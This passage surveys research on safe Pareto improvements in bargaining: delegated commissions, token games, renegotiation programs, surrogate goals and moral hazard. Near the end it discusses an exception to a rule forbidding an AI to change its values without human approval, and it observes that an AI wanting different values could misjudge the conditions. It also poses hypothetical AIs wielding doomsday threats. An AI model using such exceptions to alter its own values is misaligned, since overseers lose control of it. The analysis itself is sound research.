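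Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The parliaments do not know what the commissions will do, and game theory has no agreed method for predicting it. The parliaments may also be unable to agree on a fixed outcome. No outcome gives the two countries a total payoff of more than 2, so if each parliament expects its own commission to win the desert, no agreement can give both parliaments what they expect.

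Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, but reward them as if a clash of demands still meant war:

| Rewards to the commissions | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **No army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same choice as before, with the same rewards. If both demand the desert, each commission suffers the penalty for a war, but there is no war and each country gets 1. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got with armies.

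Each country therefore gains 4 units whenever both commissions demand the desert, and loses nothing otherwise. If each commission independently demands it a quarter of the time, each country gains 0.25 units on average. If each demands it half the time, the average gain is 1 unit. The parliaments can adopt the plan without knowing how often the commissions will demand the desert.

Banning armies would not be safe without the penalty for a harmless clash. If the parliaments banned armies but rewarded their commissions according to the countries' true payoffs, each commission would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both would always demand it, and each country would always get 1. A country whose commission would have won the desert outright would then get 1 instead of 2.

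Each parliament must also make its instructions depend on the other giving matching ones, because a country that disarms alone gets −5. In a program game, both could submit a program that plays the changed game against a copy of itself and otherwise raises an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can be an equilibrium of such a game if the original way of playing gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it.

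### Why the commissions should play both games alike

The plan works only if the commissions behave in the changed game as they would have in the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this:

- Delegates never choose an action if another one would be better whatever the other side did. Removing such an action, which game theorists call strictly dominated, does not change how delegates play the rest of the game.
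- If two games have no dominated actions and have the same structure, delegates play them in the same way. Two games have the same structure if renaming the actions and changing the scale of each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

These assumptions link the outcomes of different games. Each link, called an outcome correspondence, is a claim of the form "if playing this game would lead to war, playing that one would lead to two unarmed demands". The first assumption means that the commissions play the full Demand Game as if only the four armed outcomes existed. The second means that they play this reduced game just as they would play the unarmed version. Together, the two links match every outcome that could have happened in the original game with one in the changed game that is at least as good for both countries. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a changed game is an SPI exactly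 when such a correspondence exists.

To show that the assumptions are consistent with each other, they imagine that each delegate follows a book, which the parliaments never need to see. The book has one page for every possible game structure, and each page recommends one action. In a new game, the delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page that matches the structure of the remaining game, and follows its recommendation.

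Real negotiators may not behave this way, because names and settings affect how people play. A commission might back down more easily when armies are at the border than when it risks only a bonus. Suppose Aliceland's commission would have given way to an armed Bobbesia but holds firm when there are no armies. Bobbesia then gets 1 instead of 2, so the change was not safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any relevant context as part of the game, but they do not model it. The assumption about dominated actions is also doubtful if delegates can make further commitments or play the game repeatedly.

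A small change to the game can also prevent the assumptions from yielding a useful SPI. Suppose Aliceland had a second way to invade, with the same results against an armed Bobbesia but slightly different ones against an unarmed Bobbesia. The assumptions would no longer be enough to derive the plan, although it seems intuitively that the plan would still work. Adding an assumption about duplicate actions solves this problem.

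### Changing only one delegate

Sometimes one side can produce an SPI by changing only its own delegate, as with a surrogate goal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two owners each send out a robot to work on project 1 or project 2. The robots are more effective together, but the first owner prefers project 1 and the second prefers project 2. They also share a resource, which the first robot has an incentive to steal and the second can guard at some loss to both sides. By default, the first robot steals and the second guards. If the first robot could not steal, the second robot would stop guarding.

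| Projects chosen by the first and second robots | Stealing and guarding | No stealing, no guarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both owners do better in every row, but a promise not to steal doesn't by itself guarantee that both end up better off. With the payoffs in the last column, the first robot never does worse by choosing project 1, so it has less reason to compromise on project 2. The second owner could then get only 3, when it might have got 4 without the promise. The first owner therefore also has to make its robot value the four combinations at 4, 1, 1 and 2, as it did before. The second robot's payoffs all rise by the same amount, so its incentives don't change.

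An owner who alone can make binding commitments could try to take more than this, for example by committing their robot to project 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, as people do when they reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. An SPI gives the other side no such reason to retaliate.

### Finding an improvement

Under the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has a useful SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even with only two players. A proposed solution is therefore easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The parties must find a part of the original game with the same structure as the part their delegates would actually play, but with better outcomes. This is like searching a large network for a copy of a smaller one.

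The running time of Oesterheld and Conitzer's method grows as m to the power l, where m is the players' total number of actions and l is the number left after removing the dominated ones. In the Demand Game, m is 8 and l is 4, which gives 4,096, a trivial number for a computer. With 100 actions, of which 20 remain, the figure is 1 followed by 40 zeros.

Most of the difficulty comes from the huge number of possible changed games. A later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), considers someone who must choose a game for others to play from a fixed list. If this person may make any assumptions at all about how the games' outcomes correspond, finding the safe improvements can still be extremely hard. But for natural assumptions, including the two above, linking the correspondences step by step finds every safe improvement on the list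 reasonably quickly.

### Simulated conflict

The parties can also keep their demands and change how they settle a conflict. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, they bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. The Center classes this as a form of renegotiation.

In the earlier example of two evenly matched states dividing $100, each could expect $30 from fighting. If they instead accept the result of an accurate simulation of the war, each still has an even chance of winning the whole sum but avoids the $20 cost of fighting, so each can expect $50.

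A lottery with even odds would have the same average result and be much easier to organise, but the states would have to agree on the odds. If each is certain it would win, each will expect more from war than from the lottery. Both would accept a simulation they believed to be accurate, since each would expect to win it. But they would have to trust the simulator with their military secrets, and each could gain by exaggerating its strength.

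Oesterheld and Conitzer model lotteries by letting the delegates choose between tokens that stand for the original actions. If the actions the tokens stand for would have led to war, the countries draw lots between peaceful outcomes. Otherwise, they carry out those actions. The delegates still value each combination of tokens as they would have valued the original outcome, so they bargain as before.

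This flexibility makes SPIs much easier to find. The parties can replace just one bad outcome, so they only have to check whether some lottery would be better for everyone than one of the outcomes their delegates might reach. A computer can check this in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the game gets larger.

Replacing the conflict can sometimes remove the reward for winning it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention the game of Chicken, in which drivers earn their friends' admiration by accepting a grave risk. If a lottery replaced the crash, their friends would have nothing to admire. Similarly, a state that fights partly to impress other rivals might gain less from winning a simulated war than a real one.

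One of the two historical precedents the Center names is single combat, in which each army sends a champion and both sides agree to accept the result. This can save many lives, but the champions' skill may not reflect the strength of their armies, so a side that would have won the battle can lose the duel. Single combat is therefore not necessarily a safe improvement. The losers may also go back on their word. In the biblical story, Goliath promises that the Philistines will serve the Israelites if he loses, but they run away when David kills him.

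Counting coup was a custom among peoples of the North American plains. A warrior won honour by touching an enemy, often with a stick, and getting away. The touch showed that he had come close enough to strike, without the injury of a real blow. But a coup did not oblige the enemy to concede anything, and plains warriors also killed one another.

A simulated war could reflect both sides' real strength better than a duel, and unlike a coup, its result would be binding. But the loser would still have its whole army, so only a commitment would stop it from fighting for real, whereas the loser of a real war often cannot resist the winner's terms.

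### Promises that others can check afterwards

Paying a commission to dread a harmless clash works only if the other side can tell what the commission really wants. When people with a stake in the result make the decisions themselves, nobody can inspect their motives that closely. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore looks for SPIs based on promises that others can check afterwards from what the parties did. Courts could enforce such promises, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

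The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to use certain actions. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob expects this and insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but makes the deal less valuable. If Alice promises their friends that she will not use loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. Each can make a low, medium or high demand, and her promise leaves both 1 unit better off in all nine combinations. For example, if Alice makes a high demand and Bob a low one, their payoffs rise from 6 and 2 to 7 and 3. Once the loopholes are gone, however, Bob is indifferent between a simple contract and a complicated one in this example, so he needs at least a slight reason to prefer the complicated one.

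In a token game, which is more elaborate, the parties write down their moves, reveal them at the same time, and then do whatever they agreed in advance for that combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. By default, both would claim only the disputed part, because the world would turn against a country if it alone claimed the other's territory.

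| Moves | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries do after the token moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | A 20 per cent chance of sharing the disputed part, and a 40 per cent chance for each country of winning control of the whole seaway |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | A two-thirds chance that the first country wins the whole seaway and a one-third chance that the second does |
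| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | An even chance of sharing the disputed part or fighting over it |

If each country expects to get 5, no fixed agreement can satisfy both, because their payoffs never total more than 7. The token game still makes every outcome better for at least one country and worse for neither. Each of its payoffs is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2, so the two games have the same structure and the countries should play them the same way.

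The agreement leaves half of the wars in place, and it would not work without them. The countries are choosing for themselves and know their true payoffs, so a clash in the token game has to be bad enough to make them bargain as before. If they could replace every war with a peaceful division worth 2 to each, sending the navy would never be worse than announcing, and neither country would have much reason to back down. Keeping the agreement therefore sometimes means fighting a war that both countries would by then prefer to avoid. An observer can easily check whether they fought, but it is hard to imagine a court ordering them to fight.

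Token games cannot help in the Demand Game either. When one country wins the desert or both refrain, the two countries already share the largest possible total, so a safe change must leave those payoffs unchanged. Rescaling a player's payoffs means multiplying them all by one number and adding another, and any rescaling that leaves 0, 1 and 2 unchanged also leaves −3 unchanged, so war must stay as damaging as before. Disarmament fails for the same reason. The delegation plan avoids the problem because the commissions' rewards can differ from the countries' actual payoffs.

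Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises that depend on what a player would otherwise have done, which they call the player's default. Suppose everyone knows that a player plans to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Once the paper appears, others know the player's default and can check whether the player kept a promise such as "if the paper tells me to steal, I will refrain". If every player can reveal its default, they can agree to replace a bad outcome with a better one and leave all other outcomes unchanged. This works in the Demand Game, where the countries could agree to refrain whenever both would otherwise have gone to war.

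Such evidence will often be unavailable. If Aliceland merely announced its default, it could gain by claiming that it would have demanded the desert, since a clash would no longer harm it.

| Kind of change | What the parties need | Difficulty of finding an SPI |
|---|---|---|
| New rewards for delegates | Proof of what the delegates want | NP-complete |
| Disarmament | A way to punish the use of a forbidden action | NP-complete |
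| Token game with lotteries | Simultaneous moves, a shared source of chance, and enforcement of the result | Polynomial time |
| Token game without lotteries | Simultaneous moves and enforcement of the result | Polynomial time for any fixed number of parties |
| One party acts on its default | Proof of what that party would have done | NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem |
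| All parties act on their defaults | Proof of what every party would have done | Polynomial time |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that even checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Researchers generally believe that problem is harder than those that can be solved efficiently but easier than the NP-complete ones. All these results describe the worst case, so particular disputes may be much simpler.

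The changes that are easiest to find tend to require more of the parties. If all the parties can prove what they would have done, they hardly need to search for a change, but this proof is probably the hardest to provide. Promises not to use a particular weapon or tactic are much easier to check, but they help in fewer disputes.

### Disagreeing over which improvement to adopt

A dispute may have many SPIs, and the parties may prefer different ones. In the Demand Game, suppose the countries agree to settle clashes with a lottery that gives Aliceland the desert with probability r. After a clash, Aliceland gets 2r on average and Bobbesia gets 2 − 2r, while a war would have given each −3. The lottery is therefore an SPI for every r from 0 to 1. But compared with war, Aliceland gains 5 units per clash if r is 1 and only 3 if r is 0, and the reverse is true for Bobbesia.

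If Aliceland will take part only when r is 1 and Bobbesia only when r is 0, their instructions do not match, so both bargain in the original way, with the original risk of war. The Center calls this the SPI selection problem, because disagreement over which SPI to use recreates the bargaining problem that SPIs were meant to solve.

Even if a simulated war is meant to copy the result of a real one, the two sides could disagree about which simulator to use. A real war would depend on weather, morale, allies and luck, and each side would prefer a simulator that treated these in its favour. Two simulators could both be safe improvements on war and still produce different winners.

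The parties could agree on a rule for choosing among SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that, when lotteries are available, a computer can efficiently find the SPI that maximizes the smallest gain to any party in any outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do something similar for weighted totals of the parties' payoffs in an earlier version of *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. But a party that would do better under another rule has no obvious reason to accept either of these. Although the parties don't have to agree on how to divide the desert fairly, they may still have to agree on how to divide what they save by not fighting over it. Renegotiation programs that propose a whole set of acceptable outcomes offer a partial solution.

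## Whether each side would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

If every party adopts the same SPI, each ends up at least as well off as before. But each party decides for itself whether to adopt it, and may have good reasons to decline. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three. The other parties may adopt the SPI and bargain harder because a clash will now do less damage. They may not adopt it and bargain harder against anyone who has. Or the parties may each insist on a different SPI.

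Similar fears can defeat a much simpler remedy. Suppose two AIs are each about to lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource, and each could promise to drop its demand if the other made the same one. An AI that promised this would give its rival a reason to demand 60 per cent and wait for it to give way. Each may therefore prefer a demand it can't take back.

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would individually choose an SPI. They assumed that each agent maximises its expected payoff, given beliefs about the others that may be mistaken. They studied program games, in which the players' programs can read each other's code.

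### Programs that renegotiate

Any program can be turned into a renegotiation program by wrapping some extra instructions around it:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    follow the original program
else:
    work out what the two original programs would do
    if they would clash, and both sides propose
    the same improvement on the clash:
        carry out that improvement
    else:
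        do what the original programs would have done
```

In an example from the Center, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get them. The renegotiating versions of these programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each side try to seize control without using the device. The two AIs still fight, but the device doesn't destroy what they are fighting over.

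The earlier meeting-time example, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game, shows why a player might want such a program. Alice prefers slot 1 and Bob prefers slot 2. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob: slot 1 | Bob: slot 2 | Bob: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

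Suppose Alice's original program always names slot 1, and she adds an offer to move to slot 3 after a clash. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something else, she gets what she would have got anyway. If his program also proposes slot 3, she gets 1 instead of 0. If she expects a clash 40 per cent of the time and thinks Bob will propose slot 3 in half of those cases, the offer adds 0.2 to her expected payoff. She can't lose by making the offer as long as Bob's program doesn't treat her worse for it.

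DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for program games in general. If players are certain that nobody will punish them for renegotiating, each does at least as well with some renegotiation program as with any other program. A player might be indifferent between the two, so the proof also assumes that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

### Offering a set of outcomes

So far, Alice and Bob have to propose exactly the same improvement, so they face the SPI selection problem again. If she proposes slot 3 and he proposes tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, their programs clash as before, although either proposal would have been better for both.

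DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to pick one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Suppose Alice accepts anything that gives Bob no more than 1, and Bob accepts anything that gives Alice no more than 1. The best outcome in the overlap is slot 3. If Bob turns out to be willing to accept slot 1, Alice still gets a payoff of 3.

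The players have to use the same rule, much as they would need to settle on a programming language. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over which one, because a player who dislikes a rule can adjust which outcomes they accept to get the same result as under another rule.

Using the same set against every opponent can leave a player worse off. Suppose Alice's and Bob's sets would otherwise overlap only at a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of slot 1 and a 20 per cent chance of no meeting, which is worth 2.4 to her and 0.8 to him. If Alice adds slot 3 to her set and Bob accepts it too, the rule might pick slot 3, which is worth 1.4 less to her than the lottery. She therefore needs a program that first reads Bob's program and then adds only outcomes at least as good for her as the one they would have reached. Here it would add outcomes worth at least 2.4 to her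 and exactly 1 to Bob.

The limit on Bob's payoff protects Alice. Suppose she also offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each of them. Bob might then stop accepting slot 1 to secure the coin toss, and Alice would get 2 instead of the 3 she could have had. If every option she adds gives him 1, the same as slot 1, he gains nothing by becoming more demanding.

### What the guarantee is worth

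An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the Scheduling Game, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and so is any lottery between them. The Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, is the list of each player's lowest payoff across the efficient outcomes, which here is 1 for Alice and 1 for Bob.

The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues is that, given certain beliefs, each player does at least as well by extending its set of acceptable outcomes in the way just described. If all the players do so, each gets at least its PMM payoff, even if they disagree on a fair split or predict each other incorrectly. The economist Matthew Rabin had shown that players who talk before a game can secure the PMM if they know each other's strategies, but may fail to if their beliefs can be wrong.

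Alice would also get 1 by giving in completely and accepting slot 2, so the theorem means that standing firm can't leave her worse off than giving in. In the first worked example, the efficient outcomes are that nobody makes a threat or that the target concedes 4 units. The PMM is 0 for the threatener and −4 for the target, while an executed threat gives them −1 and −10. The two sides might reach the PMM by having the target destroy 4 units of its own property instead of handing them over. If the threatened harm were 1,000 and the demand were still 4, the target would still lose only 4.

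The guarantee is much weaker if surrender is terrible. In the Demand Game, the two countries could lose 3 each in a war over the desert. If they consider only the four outcomes in which both have armies, the PMM is 0 for each, which is better than war. But the full game also includes outcomes in which one country is unarmed and loses 5 while the other gains 5. These are efficient too, because the winner can't do as well in any other outcome. They lower the PMM to −5 for each country, so the guarantee no longer rules out war. More generally, the theorem gives agents little protection if a rival might demand everything they have.

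### Why the theorem can't promise more

Alice and Bob would stop at slot 3, even though a coin toss between their favourite slots would be worth 2 to each. Slot 3 has an advantage for a player who still hopes to win, because from a payoff of 1 each they could move to slot 1 without making Bob worse off, or to slot 2 without making Alice worse off. Once they have settled on 2 each, neither can get 3 except at the other's expense.

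Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. Suppose there are ten rounds and both payoffs must rise in each. Alice believes that by the last round Bob will probably accept an outcome worth 2.9 to her and 1.1 to him, so she raises her offer to him by only 0.01 per round, from 1 to 1.1. If Bob believes the same about her, he does the same. After ten rounds they each have only 1.1, even though renegotiation succeeded in every round. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems of this kind, for any number of rounds, rational players can have beliefs that lead them to an outcome arbitrarily close to the PMM.

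Even the PMM depends on how players break ties. The argument shows only that Alice does no worse by adding the recommended outcomes, and a similar argument applies to adding only her favourite, slot 1. If she did that and Bob added only his favourite, slot 2, their sets still wouldn't overlap and they would get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who expects the same payoff either way will plausibly prefer the larger set, because it leaves more chances to agree. This seems reasonable, but a player who cares about looking tough might choose the smaller set.

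### What the players have to believe

The theorem assumes that players know each other's payoffs and are certain that nobody will treat them worse for renegotiating or for adding the recommended outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider the second assumption mild, since punishing someone for a harmless offer seems pointless.

The Center is less sure. An agent may avoid studying its counterpart in detail, for fear that the counterpart will exploit whatever the agent responds to. The agent may then rely on a crude sign, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder with those that do. Suppose one counterpart in ten would have given Alice slot 1 but insists on slot 2 when it sees that she renegotiates. If her program doesn't give way, she loses 3 units in a tenth of cases, an average loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 she expected to gain.

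The second algorithm that DiGiovanni and colleagues give, which uses sets of outcomes, also has a flaw. The Center credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing it out. Suppose that, before Alice extends her set, Bob's program would accept slot 1 because holding out for slot 2 would risk getting nothing. Under the algorithm, Alice offers slot 3 as a fallback to any program of the same general kind, however aggressively it renegotiates. Bob can now remove slot 1 from his set and still get 1 from the fallback, which is no less than slot 1 would have given him. Alice gets 1 instead of 3. She therefore has a reason not to extend her set, and the assumption that nobody would punish her for extending it looks doubtful.

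The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional. Alice would offer slot 3 only if Bob's program accepts everything it would have accepted without her offer. If he removes slot 1 from his set, he loses the fallback, so he has no reason to remove it. The Center thinks this repair looks straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

The repair also requires Alice to be able to tell what Bob's program would have done if hers had been different. DiGiovanni and colleagues make the strong assumption that players can check this exactly. A player could perhaps work it out from a short program, but a large AI system might respond to small changes in ways that even its designers can't foresee. The Center wants to know whether surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty. If a principal gave its AI a surrogate goal and delegated everything to it, others might only have to verify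 that the AI had the goal. They could then infer that it had no reason to bargain more aggressively than before.

Finally, the theorem applies to players who commit independently of each other. In reality, one player might announce its commitment first to influence the others. Advanced AIs might also respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment. The Center says it has found in unpublished work that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, though it still has to check this more carefully.

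### Demanding more because conflict is cheaper

SPIs can create moral hazard, just as insurance sometimes leads people to take more risks because they will not bear the full cost of an accident. A renegotiation program keeps the demands of the original program, but its owner may have chosen an original program with higher demands, expecting renegotiation to make any conflict less harmful.

In the earlier example of two AIs dividing a resource, each could safely ask for 40 per cent, and a clash left both with nothing. Demanding 60 was worthwhile only if the chance of a clash was below one third. Suppose an SPI gives each AI 20 per cent after a clash. With p as the chance of a clash, demanding 60 is now worthwhile when

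60(1 − p) + 20p > 40,

which holds whenever p is below one half. If both AIs put the chance at 40 per cent, they would have asked for 40 and got it without the SPI. With the SPI, both demand 60 and end up with 20.

Counterparts who foresee this will take part only if their doing so doesn't lead to higher demands. The Center has two candidates for what that condition should be. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. An agent can satisfy one without the other:

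| Situation | Agent's demand |
|---|---|
| The counterpart takes part | 60% |
| The counterpart unexpectedly declines | 60% |
| The agent knew beforehand that the counterpart would decline | 50% |

This agent satisfies participation independence, because its demand is 60 per cent in both of the first two rows. It violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known it couldn't rely on the SPI. If the counterpart declines and demands 50 per cent, the two demands add up to 110 per cent and the parties have a real conflict. Without the SPI, they would have split the resource evenly.

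Under participation independence, a counterpart who joins faces the same demand as one who refuses, so joining doesn't weaken its bargaining position. Renegotiation programs meet this condition when players choose them independently, because the programs make their original demands whether or not the counterpart joins. In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make joining worthwhile for each player.

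Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the case for it is less settled. This property would ensure that adding an SPI to an AI did not make conflict with agents that don't use SPIs more likely.

Threats give another reason to want foreknowledge independence. In the first worked example, a threatener is deterred only by the 1 unit it loses after each refusal, and the PMM removes that loss. A threatener who expects the target to take part can therefore gain from threatening anyone who might concede. Without the PMM, a target that refuses nine times in ten would receive no threats from a threatener who knew this. With it, the target is threatened and loses 4 units each time, either by conceding or through the fallback. Once the threat has been made, the target still does better to take part, since the alternative is to lose 10. Participation independence doesn't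 prevent this, because the threatener may have committed itself to threaten whether or not the target takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, the threatener would not have made the threat.

Foreknowledge independence draws partly on Baumann's threatener-neutrality, but it is probably even harder to achieve, because it involves comparing an agent's demand with the one the agent would have made if it had believed something else.

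### Kovařík's bandits

Vojtěch Kovařík argues that people have underestimated this problem. For an SPI to work fully as intended, the parties must do everything else as if it did not exist, including choosing and training their delegates.

In his example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. Normally the bandits carry weapons and the caravan gives in. Under an SPI, the bandits come unarmed, and the caravan is supposed to respond as if they were armed.

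| Merchant's instruction | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan still gives in, both sides gain 1 unit. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits does better to tell the caravan to resist, which is worth 9 units instead of 4. Resisting remains the better instruction as long as more than half of the bandits come unarmed. Unarmed bandits lose 1 unit each time the caravan resists, though they would lose 2 if they brought weapons.

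This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose there are many merchants and many groups of bandits, and the more successful methods spread. Bandits who use the SPI will at first outperform those who don't, and then merchants who resist will outperform those who give in. A merchant might come to favour tougher caravan leaders just because they seem to get better results. Bandits who can visibly commit in advance would refuse the SPI, because their weapons force the caravan to give in.

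It might not be bad if the bandits gave up and became farmers. But Kovařík also considers a version in which rangers charge travellers a fee to protect them from monsters in the forest. If the SPI makes it pointless for the rangers to collect their fee, they leave and the merchant stops trading. The merchant ends up with 0 and the rangers with 1, whereas each had 3 before anyone thought of the SPI.

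One reply is that the caravan should make a stronger commitment. It would work out how often to resist if all bandits were armed, then resist just as often when they come unarmed. Sensible bandits would leave their weapons at home only for caravans that had committed to this. Kovařík accepts that this would solve the problem but doesn't see how people could do it. Once unarmed robbery is common, it is hard to say what the merchant would have done in a world without it.

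Oesterheld replied that he and other proponents of SPIs already knew about the requirement, and that it isn't always so unrealistic. The requirement would cause trouble if someone planned to hand their affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years and that plan changed many of their decisions in the meantime. But an agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. SPIs could also be used for isolated disputes. For example, two people could send lawyers to negotiate and contract to pay them according to the payoffs of the changed game. Each might beg their lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have no reason to listen. The choice of lawyer remains a problem, because a client who knows that a clash will be harmless may hire a more aggressive one.

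Kovařík also objects that an agent that expects to bargain repeatedly might refuse an SPI that would benefit it, hoping for a better offer next time. Another objection is that companies might use SPIs to avoid price wars, which are costly for them but good for their customers. He also asks why people don't already use SPIs if they work. One answer is that they do without noticing, as when they shout at each other instead of fighting. Another is that human institutions find it hard to make credible commitments. He guesses that SPIs will turn out to be a more formal version of methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. He still thinks they are worth studying, partly because AIs may be more transparent than people and better at making commitments.

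### Better than the default, but perhaps not the best

An SPI can improve on the parties' default behaviour and still be a poor choice, because some third strategy might be better than both. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. In the worked example, a target with a surrogate goal still loses 2.8 units per threat, while one that always refuses loses only 0.2 per potential threatener if 2 per cent of them are undeterred. It is unclear why a target that can commit to refusing would instead adopt a surrogate goal and keep conceding 70 per cent of the time.

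According to the Center, one way to close the gap is to find an SPI that improves on any strategy the parties might choose, so that the choice of default doesn't matter, and DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do this. A target that prefers to refuse all threats can put that policy inside a renegotiation program. The target still refuses, but it has a fallback if a stubborn threatener carries out the threat. This answer depends on the same assumptions about beliefs as their theorem, and on the repair to their algorithm.

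Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision in two. An agent would first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, holding everything else fixed, and only then consider other commitments, such as refusing more threats. In the first step, it would prefer the surrogate goal to the default. By the second, it would already care about the surrogate goal, so it would have no reason to become reckless with it. But the agent has to keep the two decisions separate, even if it could do better for itself by considering them together, and threateners would need some evidence that it had kept them separate.

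### Losing the option

An agent can lose the chance to use an SPI by making decisions in the wrong order. The Center calls this lock-out and distinguishes two forms. In incentive lock-out, agents could still use an SPI, but earlier decisions have left some of them with no reason to agree to it. This might happen if an AI has already fixed its demands, expecting conflict to do little damage. In implementation lock-out, an agent can no longer carry out an SPI.

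A sensible safety rule could cause the second form. Developers might forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk that the AI would act against its developers' wishes.

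That may be too optimistic, since the AI would have to judge for itself whether a new goal counted as a surrogate and whether people could not be reached. An AI that wanted different values would have a motive to misjudge both. The rule might also do less harm than the example implies. An agent can respond to surrogate threats as if they were real, or use a renegotiation program, without changing its values in general. Developers who worry about the exception could allow those methods instead.

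An agent that follows advice to keep its options open by delaying all its commitments might also delay the ones that would make an SPI possible. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If SPIs also turn out to be harder to agree on once another agent has committed, waiting could itself lock the agent out of an SPI. The Center hopes to produce a checklist of simple warning signs for developers and AIs. It may drop the plan if most of the risk comes from broad races to commit, which a checklist would do little to slow.

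The Center expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without special effort by people. All parties stand to gain, and even an AI with bad goals has no obvious reason to sabotage something that benefits it too. But the Center doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, and it gives no probability. AIs may become very capable in other ways without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. Even if all agents keep the option of using SPIs, they may start only after the first serious conflicts have broken out.

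The theory partly supports both the optimism and the caution. It shows that agents with their own goals and mistaken beliefs about each other can still have reason to avoid the worst outcomes. However, the proof needs repair, and it assumes that agents can inspect each other far more closely than anyone can inspect today's AI systems. A renegotiation program also helps only if the other side has one. If each agent independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the option to renegotiate, the chance that both agents in a pair have it is 81 per cent, and the chance that all agents in a group of ten have it is about 35 per cent.

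## How much of the case for a single controller remains

The argument for a single controller depends on rivals carrying out threats that destroy much of the future's potential value. Refusing to give in to threats and using threat-resistant bargaining rules, when they work, make threats rarer. Surrogate goals and renegotiation reduce the harm from threats that are carried out.

| Policy | Fewer threats? | Smaller concessions? | Less harm from an executed threat? | Needs the other side's cooperation? | What others must verify |
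|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed refusal | Yes, if refusal is likely enough | Yes | No | No, but the threatener has to adapt to it | That the target will refuse |
| Threat-resistant bargaining rule | Yes, though some conditional threats still pay | Yes, with the same exception | No | Yes, unless one side uses the rule only to decide what to refuse | What each side can do and what it wants |
| Surrogate goal | No | No | Yes | A little: the threatener has to aim at the surrogate | That the delegate will respond to both kinds of threat alike |
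| Renegotiation | No, and it may encourage them | No | Yes, down to roughly the loss from giving in | Yes | How the other program would have behaved without the offer |

No policy does all three jobs, and each job depends on what others can check. A commenter on the essay *iran and fdt* points out that functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat only when the threatener can simulate the target well and acts on the result, a condition that almost never holds. Agents that can read each other's code might meet this condition more often than people do.

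### Removing the reward or removing the harm

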